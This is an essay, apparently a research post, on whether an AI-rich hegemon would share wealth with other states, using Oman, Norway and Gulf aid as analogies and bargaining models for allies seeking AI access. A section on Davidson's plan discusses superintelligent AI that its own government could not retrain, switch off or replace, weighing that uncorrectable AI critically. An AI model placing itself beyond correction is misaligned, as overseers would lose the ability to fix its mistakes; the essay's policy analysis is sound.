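*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per head a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over about the same period. Infant deaths normally cover only the first year of life, so these figures may understate the gap.

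Each existing theory explains only one of the two countries. Beblawi and other rentier-state theorists expect rulers to keep people quiet with benefits. Formal models of dictatorship predict neglect, because a ruler who lives on rents gains little from a healthy and educated workforce and may fear that educated people will organize. Eibl and Hertog treat neglect as the normal outcome and argue that rulers start to share when an organized mass movement threatens to take over the central government, because giving up part of the rents is better than losing all of them.

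Two successive sultans of Oman spent oil money differently. Sultan Said told British diplomats that they had lost India because they "educated the people". His budget for 1968, when oil money was already coming in, gave 75 percent to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. By then a regional rebellion had become a Marxist movement to free the whole country, and its main grievance was poverty amid the new oil wealth. In 1970, after a second movement began attacks elsewhere in Oman, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. The country had 3 schools that year and 68 by 1973. Qaboos also kept increasing military spending, since oil paid for both. He had defeated the rebels by 1976, but the government has continued to provide generous services.

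British advisers had unusual influence in Oman, so Eibl and Hertog also tested the argument on countries around the world. They used countries that faced no such movement to estimate how each threatened country would have developed without one. The table gives the average difference over the 15 years after a serious threat appeared. Oil-rich countries are those that consistently received at least $500 per head in oil rents.

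| Outcome | Threat to the central government, oil-rich country | Separatist threat, oil-rich country | Threat to the central government, other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary school enrollment, in percentage points | +15.0 | +0.4 (no clear effect) | −0.5 (no clear effect) |
| Primary school enrollment, in percentage points | +9.7 | −8.9 | −5.9 |
| Equal access to health care (0 to 4) | +0.25 | +0.06 (no clear effect) | −0.01 (no clear effect) |
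| Equal access to education (0 to 4) | +0.22 | +0.36 | −0.09 (borderline) |

Only oil-rich governments that might lose the capital city improved services of every kind. Governments without oil had the same motive but could not easily pay for schools and soldiers at once. Separatists had no consistent effect on services, probably because better services would not give them the self-rule they want. Governments tend to treat separatism as a military problem, and some punish the region by withdrawing services.

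These results rest on few cases. The estimate for secondary schools comes from nine threatened countries, and the estimates for separatism in oil states come from three to five. The effect also appears only for leftist movements, which are the most likely to demand redistribution. It disappears when mineral rents or foreign aid replace oil, although those sums are much smaller.

Repression increased after every kind of threat, so rulers used benefits alongside force. Eibl and Hertog also expect that rulers would rather hand out benefits than allow representative institutions, because benefits leave them in control. A hegemon that reasoned the same way would share its wealth with other states but would not accept binding rules.

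### Which foreign states could pose such a threat?

The closest foreign counterpart to Oman's rebels is a movement or rival that could turn many countries against the hegemon by promising their people a better life. Communism was such a threat in the early 1950s, when the United States treated Western Europe generously. A second AI power that competed for the loyalty of poorer countries might prompt similar generosity, since without such a rival those countries would have nobody else to turn to.

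A country that mainly wanted to escape the hegemon's influence, for example by building its own AI instead of renting it, would be more like a separatist region. Money would not satisfy it, and the hegemon might cut it off as a warning to others. If the comparison holds, countries that want independence can hope for less generosity from the hegemon than countries that want a share of its wealth.

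Qaboos had to provide for nearly everyone because almost any Omani might have joined the rebels. A hegemon, however, usually knows which governments can hurt it. It could pay off those and ignore the rest, much as Gulf rulers directed their aid to neighbors who might cause trouble.

Broad generosity would make more sense if the danger could come from anywhere. For instance, a small group in a poor country might use AI to design a dangerous virus. The hegemon would then want competent police, working hospitals and a cooperative government in every country. But it might try to get the same protection through surveillance, which would require less generosity.

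AI could also make force more attractive than sharing wealth. When an oil ruler represses people, soldiers may change sides. Autonomous weapons would not join a rebellion out of sympathy, so a government that relied on them would have one less reason to win people over.

### Generosity gets cheaper, and so does coercion

A sufficiently rich state could help others a great deal at little expense to itself. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from surveys in 23 countries that are home to half of the world's poor. It estimates that reducing extreme poverty to 1 percent of the world's population would cost about 0.3 percent of world GDP. That is roughly $318 billion a year, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, or about 1 percent of current US GDP. If the American economy grew tenfold and the cost stayed the same,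 the share would fall to about 0.1 percent. A country that rich would need to care only slightly about foreigners to end extreme poverty.

Rich countries have not given a larger share of their income in aid as they have grown richer. *The role of Arab funds in financing for development* (2015), a report by ESCWA, the United Nations commission for Western Asia, shows that the Development Assistance Committee, a group of mostly rich donor countries, gave 0.38 percent of its members' national income in 1975 and 0.34 percent in 2011. By 2025 the share was 0.26 percent, after the largest yearly fall on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent that year and accounted for three quarters of the fall.

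But giving a constant share of income would be enough if incomes rose far. Even after the cut, the United States gave $29 billion, about 0.1 percent of its income. The same share of an economy ten times as large would be $290 billion, nearly the cost of ending extreme poverty. The money would have to reach the poorest, though, and much aid goes elsewhere. OECD figures show that the committee's members and the EU institutions together gave more to Ukraine in 2025 than to all of sub-Saharan Africa.

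Growth might also make greed less tempting. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the technologist Eric Drexler considers two parties that could share a huge increase in resources or compete for most of it. Drexler measures the benefit on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of a party's resources is worth the same. Suppose each party starts with half of everything, and one could try to take 90 percent. If the attempt fails, it ends up with no more than it had at the start. When total resources grow by a factor of R, sharing leaves it R times as rich, and a successful grab leaves it 1.8 × R times as rich. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below

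p = 1 − ln(R) / ln(1.8 × R)

If resources grow by half, the party should try as long as the chance of failure is below 59 percent. If they grow a thousandfold, the limit falls to 8 percent, because sharing already brings nearly all the benefit.

This argument gives a hegemon reason for restraint only if the grab might fail. A hegemon facing countries that could not resist would still prefer 90 percent to 50. The argument is also weaker if leaders do not consider all of the growth at once, as Drexler acknowledges. In a year when resources grew by only 3 percent, the same formula would justify trying unless failure was at least 95 percent likely. A failed war could leave the attacker much worse off than it began, which would lower the risk of failure worth accepting in every case. Drexler also concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem however much there is to share.

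The other difficulty is that growth makes coercion cheaper too. A war that costs $300 billion takes 1 percent of American GDP today and would take 0.1 percent of an economy ten times as large. Robots could also reduce voters' opposition to wars by replacing soldiers who would otherwise die in them. Growth makes it easier for a government to do what it already wanted to, whether that is treating disease abroad or overthrowing foreign governments.

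A hegemon would also give up little by sharing things that machines can make more of, such as medicines and most manufactured goods, but it would give up more by sharing scarce ore or land. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay about what superintelligent AI would leave to humans, makes a similar point about the European settlement of America. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans, but the land may have been worth at least as much to them as the people's labor. A hegemon might likewise send a country free medicine and still take over its mines.

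### Norway's aid and its two referendums

Norway has shared its oil wealth while avoiding some commitments that would have limited its freedom. In 2025 it gave $5.7 billion in aid, or 1.03 percent of its national income, according to the OECD. No other country gave more than 1 percent, as Norway's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in *Huge Drop in Global Aid* (2026).

Yet Norwegian voters have twice refused to join the European institutions. The government applied to join the European Community in 1967, but voters rejected membership in 1972, a year after Norway began extracting oil from the North Sea. The government applied again in 1992, after a decade of low oil prices. By the second referendum, in 1994, new offshore fields had raised exports to record levels, and voters again rejected membership.

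Ross and Voeten use Norway to illustrate their finding that oil exporters avoid burdensome international commitments. They cite Moses and Jenssen, who suggest that voters could risk rejecting EU membership because Europe was very unlikely to close its market to Norwegian oil. This explains the 1994 vote better than the 1972 vote, when Norway had barely begun producing oil. Although it stayed outside the EU, Norway has adopted many of the EU's market rules through a separate agreement.

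Norway shows that rents need not make a country selfish, even if they help it stay out of institutions that would bind it. Oil probably isn't the reason for its generosity, though. Luxembourg gave 0.99 percent of its national income in aid in 2025 and Sweden gave 0.85 percent, and neither depends on oil.

An AI-rich hegemon with similar voters might behave the same way. Poor countries would gain a good deal from its gifts, but they would have no way to object if it gave less.

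### What Gulf aid was for

The Arab oil exporters have at times given far more aid than Norway. The table shows aid as a share of national income, using figures from ESCWA. The main Arab donors are Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

| Year | Arab donors | Development Assistance Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 6.64% | 0.38% |
| 1980 | 2.66% | 0.37% |
| 1989 | 1.01% | 0.34% |
| 1990 | 2.96% | 0.37% |
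| 1995 | 0.65% | 0.29% |
| 2011 | 0.46% | 0.34% |

When oil became more expensive, the Gulf states gave more aid. *How Is Foreign Aid Spent?* (Werker, Ahmed and Cohen, 2009) compared Muslim-majority countries with other developing countries between 1960 and 2003, leaving out oil producers. A $10 rise in the price of oil brought the Muslim-majority countries additional aid worth 1.16 percent of their GDP. Much of it went straight to finance ministries without conditions.

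The share of income that donors gave away followed the oil price much less closely. It fell by more than half between 1975 and 1980, although the price jumped at the end of that period. In 2011 oil was expensive again, but the share was less than a tenth of what it had been in 1975. ESCWA attributes the long decline partly to falls in oil revenue and partly to spending on wages and services for growing populations at home. An AI-rich government might also find new uses for its money at home, though if machines made most things cheaply, it would have less need to choose between spending at home and giving abroad.

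Politics also affected how much the Gulf states gave. The share nearly tripled in 1990, the year Iraq invaded Kuwait. *Arab Foreign Aid* finds that donors used much of their aid to keep allies in the Arab world and to reward supporters during wars. In 2025, according to the OECD, aid rose by 55.5 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 23.4 percent in Qatar but fell by 20.3 percent in Kuwait. All three sell into the same oil market, so oil prices alone cannot explain the difference. The rise in the Emirates came largely from humanitarian aid to Gaza and the West Bank.

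It is hard to tell how much of Arab countries' aid expresses solidarity and how much buys influence. In *What factors determine the allocation of aid by Arab countries*, Neumayer (2003) found that poorer, Arab, Islamic and sub-Saharan African countries were more likely to receive aid, as were those that had no diplomatic relations with Israel or voted like Saudi Arabia in the United Nations. But Muslim countries might have voted with Saudi Arabia anyway, so the pattern does not show that aid bought their votes.

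Later work on Saudi Arabia also finds mixed motives. *What determines Saudi Arabia's development finance* reports that from 2015 to 2020 the kingdom gave more to poorer countries and to those it had strong commercial ties with. *Saudi Arabia's foreign aid* (2023) reports that the kingdom used aid for political control in neighboring Yemen.

Both motives favor particular countries. Solidarity favored fellow Arabs and Muslims, while the search for influence favored neighbors and allies. A poor country that shared no religion, language or border with an AI-rich hegemon and had no support to offer against a rival might benefit little from either motive.

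Countries that receive aid can come to depend on it. Somalia received aid averaging 18.5 percent of its GDP between 1969 and 1990, according to SFU Beedie. Its president, Siad Barre, used growing Gulf aid to favor the clans around him. When the oil price fell in the mid-1980s and the aid shrank, the excluded clans took up arms. Barre's policies had caused much of their anger, but the loss of aid left him less able to contain it.

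### Voters and reputation

Some governments give because their citizens want them to. Donor Tracker's *Donor Profile Norway* (2025) describes broad political support for spending 1 percent of national income on aid. In 2022 Norway's government proposed cutting this to 0.75 percent while the war in Ukraine was raising the country's income. Critics at home and abroad objected that aid was not keeping pace with those gains, and the government dropped the plan that December.

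Europe could hardly have threatened to stop buying Norwegian gas at the time, so the episode suggests that criticism can influence a state that others cannot punish. Nobody can say how much the foreign critics mattered compared with the domestic ones. Norway is also a small country that relies on allies for its defense, so it has more reason than a hegemon to care what others think.

American voters may not push their government to treat other countries well, since most of those in the surveys Beckley cited simply wanted their country to look after itself. Even generous voters can protect foreigners only while the government answers to voters. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that democracies respond to ordinary people partly because national power requires a strong economy, which has required an educated and fairly free workforce. Cheap AI labor would weaken that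 pressure. The treatment of foreigners would then depend more on the personal values of a few leaders or company owners, who might be much kinder or much crueler than the average voter.

A self-sufficient hegemon would hardly need the loans, allies and trade agreements that a good reputation helps a government get. But leaders also want other people to admire them, and AI cannot produce sincere admiration in foreigners, so that admiration may be one of the few things such a hegemon would still want from abroad. Leaders who wished to be remembered as benefactors, as some very rich people do, would have a reason to treat other countries well. Other leaders would rather have obedience, which they can get by threatening weaker countries.

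### Dangers that wealth does not remove

Nuclear weapons protect a country whether or not anyone needs its goods. Suppose that a hegemon could gain g by attacking another state. The attack would carry a probability q of nuclear retaliation, which would destroy a share D of the hegemon's yearly income Y. Leaving out other costs, and counting only one year's losses, the attack pays if

g > q × D × Y

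If the chance of nuclear war (q) is 1 percent and the share of income it would destroy (D) is 10 percent, the expected loss is 0.1 percent of income. A hegemon with an income of 100 expects to lose 0.1, so it would profit by seizing a mine worth 3. With an income of 10,000 it expects to lose 10, and the mine is no longer worth the risk. As AI makes a country richer, its gains from trade may shrink as a share of income, but the share it could lose in a nuclear war does not automatically shrink. This calculation leaves out the deaths, which would deter most leaders more than the economic damage.

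Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, however, and the weapons deter little besides large attacks. A nuclear-armed country could not credibly threaten to destroy a city over a tariff increase or the hegemon's withdrawal from a treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons benefit only if a nuclear-armed ally protects them or if the hegemon needs their help against a nuclear-armed rival.

Helping a powerful state does not always earn good treatment from it. The United States operates a missile-warning base in Greenland with Denmark's consent, but President Trump still threatened Denmark over the island. A government that needs a particular place for its security can pay for access or try to take control, and taking control is more tempting when the owner is weak.

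AI might also eventually undermine nuclear deterrence by helping a hegemon find an opponent's submarines and mobile launchers or shoot down its missiles. It is unclear whether any defense could be reliable enough, since even one warhead that got through could kill hundreds of thousands of people. But a hegemon that expected to have such a defense within a few years would have good reason to avoid a confrontation until then, so its restraint would be a poor guide to its later behavior.

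## Could other states secure good treatment while they still have leverage?

The United States still needs other countries for chip-making machines, factories, military bases and help against China. Those countries could use that need to bargain now for good treatment later, when AI may have made them dispensable. But they would face what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a promise isn't credible if the country making it will later have both the power and a reason to break it.

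### When is a promise worth believing?

Suppose an ally makes machines that the leading AI country needs to produce chips. In the first period, the ally ships the machines, which are worth 8 to the leader and would have sold for 4 elsewhere. In return, the leader promises access to its best AI in the second period, which is worth 10 to the ally. Providing access reduces the leader's gain by 3, partly because it uses computing power and partly because the leader gives up concessions it could have extracted by refusing. If both sides keep the deal, the ally ends up 6 better off and the leader 5.

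The leader already has the machines when its turn comes, however, so it delivers only if

v + b ≥ k

where k is the cost of delivering, v is the value of whatever the ally can still withhold, and b is anything else the leader forfeits by breaking its word. If the ally's future help is worth 5, the leader would lose 5 to save 3, so it delivers. If robots can build the machines at home by then and the ally's help is worth only 1, the leader breaks its promise. An ally that expects this won't ship the machines, and the leader then misses out on its own gain of 5. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to look for ways to make its promise believable.

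| Situation in the second period | Leader saves by breaking its promise | Leader loses by breaking it | Does the leader deliver? | Does the ally ship the machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader still needs the ally | 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Leader hardly needs the ally | 3 | 1 | No | No |
| The same, but the leader has posted a bond of 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but the ally holds shares worth 5 | 3 | 1 | No | Yes |

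A bond is something valuable that the leader forfeits if it cheats. In this example, a bond of 2 or more is enough to deter cheating, but it has to stay out of the leader's reach. That is hard to arrange when the leader can overpower whoever holds the bond.

Shares in the leader's AI companies make the ally willing to ship the machines, even though the shares don't make the leader any more likely to grant access. The shares are worth 5, and the ally gives up only 4 by shipping. The leader could still confiscate the shares, at the risk of frightening other investors. Venezuela's expropriations suggest that this risk may be small in a very profitable industry.

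Continuing dependence works without any such device. Suppose the leader needs new machines every year, and each year there is a probability p that it will still need them the next. Each round of the deal is worth 5 to the leader, so by cheating it would lose future gains of

v = 5 × p / (1 − p)

This is at least 3 as long as p is at least 37.5 percent, if the leader values later gains as much as present ones. But the deal works only if neither side knows when the leader's need will end. If both know that year ten is the last, the leader has no reason to deliver in year ten, so the ally ships nothing that year. The leader then has nothing to lose by cheating in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the deal fails from the start. Even when the deal holds, the ally keeps its access only while the leader's need lasts.

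### Remedies for the resource curse

Oil states have faced a similar problem at home, because a government that promises to spend its oil money well may change its mind once the money arrives. One remedy is a savings fund, which keeps part of the income out of the yearly budget.

Chad tried this under outside supervision. The World Bank helped finance a pipeline from Chad's oil fields to the coast of Cameroon on the condition that Chad spend most of its direct oil revenue on priorities such as health and education and save a tenth for future generations. Oil began to flow in 2003. Around the end of 2005, Chad abolished the savings fund and gave itself more freedom to spend on security. The Bank suspended its loans, but it had little leverage left because Chad already had its pipeline. Chad repaid the Bank early in 2008, ending the arrangement.

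Norway's fund has done far better, mainly because Norwegians wanted it. No outsider has to enforce its rules, and parliament could relax them.

Another remedy is to publish the figures. Under the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, companies disclose what they pay governments for oil, gas and minerals, and governments disclose what they receive. This helps citizens and lenders catch a government that cheats, which is useful only if they can do something about it. Participation is voluntary, and the United States stopped implementing the standard in 2017.

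These remedies bind only governments that accept them. Chad accepted them because it needed a pipeline. A hegemon would also need a reason to accept them, and other states can offer it one only while they still have something it wants.

### A plan for middle powers

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion*, published by Forethought in 2026, Davidson proposes how middle powers might use their leverage while they still have it. Middle powers are states with real economic or military weight but no prospect of matching the leading powers in AI. Davidson has in mind democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The plan assumes that AI will become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, and that the United States will probably reach that point first. It also assumes that the United States needs help because China might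 still get there before it.

In the plan's first stage, middle powers would trade that help for access to the best AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They would build secure data centers for AI companies in return for guaranteed access, and buy large stakes in those companies once shares are on the market. They would also use AI widely, so that the companies would lose more by cutting them off. Factories, robots and chip plants would keep them useful to whoever has the best AI.

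Davidson also wants these countries to back American foreign policy. This is probably weaker protection than it looks, because only support that a country can still withdraw counts toward v, and support already given, like machines already shipped, can't be taken back.

The plan's main threat is to side with China. If Washington refused access and Beijing offered it, middle powers would sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Davidson concedes that this is far outside what politicians would now consider. The threat could work while the race is close, since losing a supplier to a rival is worse than losing the supplier alone. Once one country has clearly won, the threat would be far less effective. One reader of the plan feared that encouraging countries to play both sides would cause chaos at an already dangerous time. Davidson lists a higher risk of war among the drawbacks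 of having more strong powers.

Davidson suggests that, to make the bargain last, allies eventually demand kill switches on American data centers, an idea credited to the AI Futures Project. Allies could then destroy the centers if the United States withdrew access. The switch would act as a very large bond. But if the data centers are worth 50 and the promise costs 3 to keep, the switch would do more than secure the promise, because the ally could use it to demand anything up to 50. The leader might also doubt that the ally would use the switch, since destroying the centers would not restore the ally's access and would invite retaliation from a much stronger country. The leader could also look for a way to disable the switch.

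### Building the promise into the AI

The second stage applies if middle powers fall hopelessly behind anyway. Davidson would have them first demand a pause in AI development, but thinks the United States might refuse. They should then insist that any superintelligent AI that is built refuse to help any country crush them. In the example, this would mean that the leader no longer makes the decision in the second period.

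Davidson's optimistic case is that the United States would give up only the option of conquering or controlling other countries, which is not an important American goal. It could still protect itself and grow as rich as it liked. In exchange, other countries would cooperate economically, leave its data centers alone and not threaten nuclear war. Their citizens would be far less wealthy than Americans but could still be very rich by today's standards, and free from American interference.

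Davidson also gives a pessimistic case, which seems stronger. A promise binds the United States only if its government cannot break it by retraining the AI, switching the AI off, replacing it with a more powerful one, changing the law or sending soldiers to destroy the computers it runs on. That amounts to permanently handing military and political power to AI, which Davidson expects many Americans to consider insane. Nobody could then correct the AI if its builders had made a mistake.

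Other countries also could not easily check that the promise was binding. Inspectors might verify how a company trained a model, but they would also need to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it later. Davidson compares that second judgment to predicting the winner of a civil war.

Davidson thinks the more realistic path is a gradual transfer of control, with no clear point at which people could no longer reverse it. That makes the proposal easier to start but leaves other countries unprotected for much of the time. A reader pointed out that the transfer would have to come soon enough to reassure the middle powers, but late enough for people to have good grounds to trust the AI.

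Middle powers could make some of Davidson's smaller demands now. They could ask to see the documents that set out how AI systems used by the American government should behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Disclosing the documents, like publishing oil revenues, would reveal a broken promise but not prevent it. Davidson wants middle powers to press early because their leverage shrinks as the United States pulls ahead.

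An AI that only refused to attack other countries would not secure them a share of the benefits of AI. Davidson therefore mentions a variant in which the AI would also guarantee other countries equal access to the best models. The United States would give up much more under this variant.

Several readers rejected the plan's starting point. One argued that middle powers should fight for a long ban on AI as generally capable as people, for the world's sake and their own.

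### Dealing with companies

Leicht, who wrote the essay on the "permanent periphery", advises countries to build data centers quickly and offer the computing power to American AI companies. In return, these countries should be able to buy any model on sale in the United States.

Leicht would rather countries make these deals with companies than with Washington, because a dispute over tariffs or defense can easily derail an agreement between governments. A company with expensive data centers in a country also has a reason to lobby against any American order to cut that country off. That opposition partly makes up for the country's inability to punish Washington itself. The think tank Chatham House similarly advises countries to trade their specialized capabilities to AI companies for guaranteed long-term access.

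The right terms for such contracts depend on the danger. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* compares a supplier that keeps raising its prices to an ordinary software vendor, and recommends that buyers keep the ability to switch models. A supplier might also want its computing power for something else and ration access, as OPEC limits oil. Buyers then need several suppliers in different places, or computers of their own. Leicht suggests preparing for a complete cutoff with secure domestic data centers for the most sensitive uses and a somewhat weaker fallback model from a close ally, such as one from the French company Mistral. None of this removes the danger entirely, and Leicht warns that running a whole economy on such emergency arrangements would bankrupt a country before the emergency came.

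A country with its own leading model would not have to rely on anyone's promise. Leicht estimates that building one would cost a group of allied democracies roughly $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. They could afford it, but Leicht doubts that their finance ministries would pay for such a speculative project, and the United States could refuse to let them buy the chips. Davidson also advises against trying.

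Events in 2026 exposed the main weakness of relying on companies, which is that their government can forbid them to honor their contracts. On June 12 Anthropic said that the US government had ordered it to block foreigners from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it disabled both, according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

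But Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, describes Washington's policy as swinging between export controls and wider access for allies. Companies may have helped widen access by lobbying, as Leicht would expect, but the allies were also demanding it.

### What governments have signed

As of early December 2026, no country appears to have obtained a binding American guarantee of access to the best AI models. Most of the agreements governments have signed commit them to work together but don't specify what anyone must deliver.

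The largest arrangement is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI requires. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU in June. Singapore Law Watch reports that members agree to encourage efforts to form partnerships on technologies including the most advanced AI models. A member could cut off another's access to these technologies without clearly violating that wording.

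India says it received a firmer assurance. S. Krishnan, the senior official in its technology ministry, said after talks with the Americans that access to AI technology, once provided, "will not be cut off", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. But he described this as an understanding, and it does not oblige the United States to provide any particular technology in the first place. He also said that countries need at least three or four reliable sources for important technologies, which suggests that India does not intend to depend on the assurance.

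In November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Preventing such leaks mostly protects the countries that already have the technology. The declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The EU did not sign. Before the signing, EU countries had objected to vague definitions and to risks to their freedom to regulate (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026).

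Other arrangements are weaker still. In June, the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, but B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) notes that the G7 has no formal powers. A technology deal between Britain and the United States came close to what Leicht recommends, but it stalled. Washington also asked AI companies not to let Britain's AI Security Institute test new models before release, then reversed the decision by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain regained access, but Washington could try to block it again.

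The most concrete commitments are to the United Arab Emirates, which signed an AI partnership with the United States in May 2025. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reports that American officials called their commitments "ironclad" at a meeting in March 2026. They promised continued access to American AI chips if the Emirates could show that it met security requirements. In July the United States also moved the country into a more trusted export-control group, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The Emirates can use the chips to run any models it can get, but access to chips does not entitle it to the best American models.

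In return, the Emirates has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. It must also build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those on its own territory, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. These investments give the Emirates a stake in the success of American AI, but the United States could freeze them in a dispute, as it once froze Iran's assets. They therefore give the Emirates more reason to behave well than they give the United States. The chips already in Abu Dhabi are better protection because the United States cannot easily take them back, though newer chips will make them less valuable within a few years.
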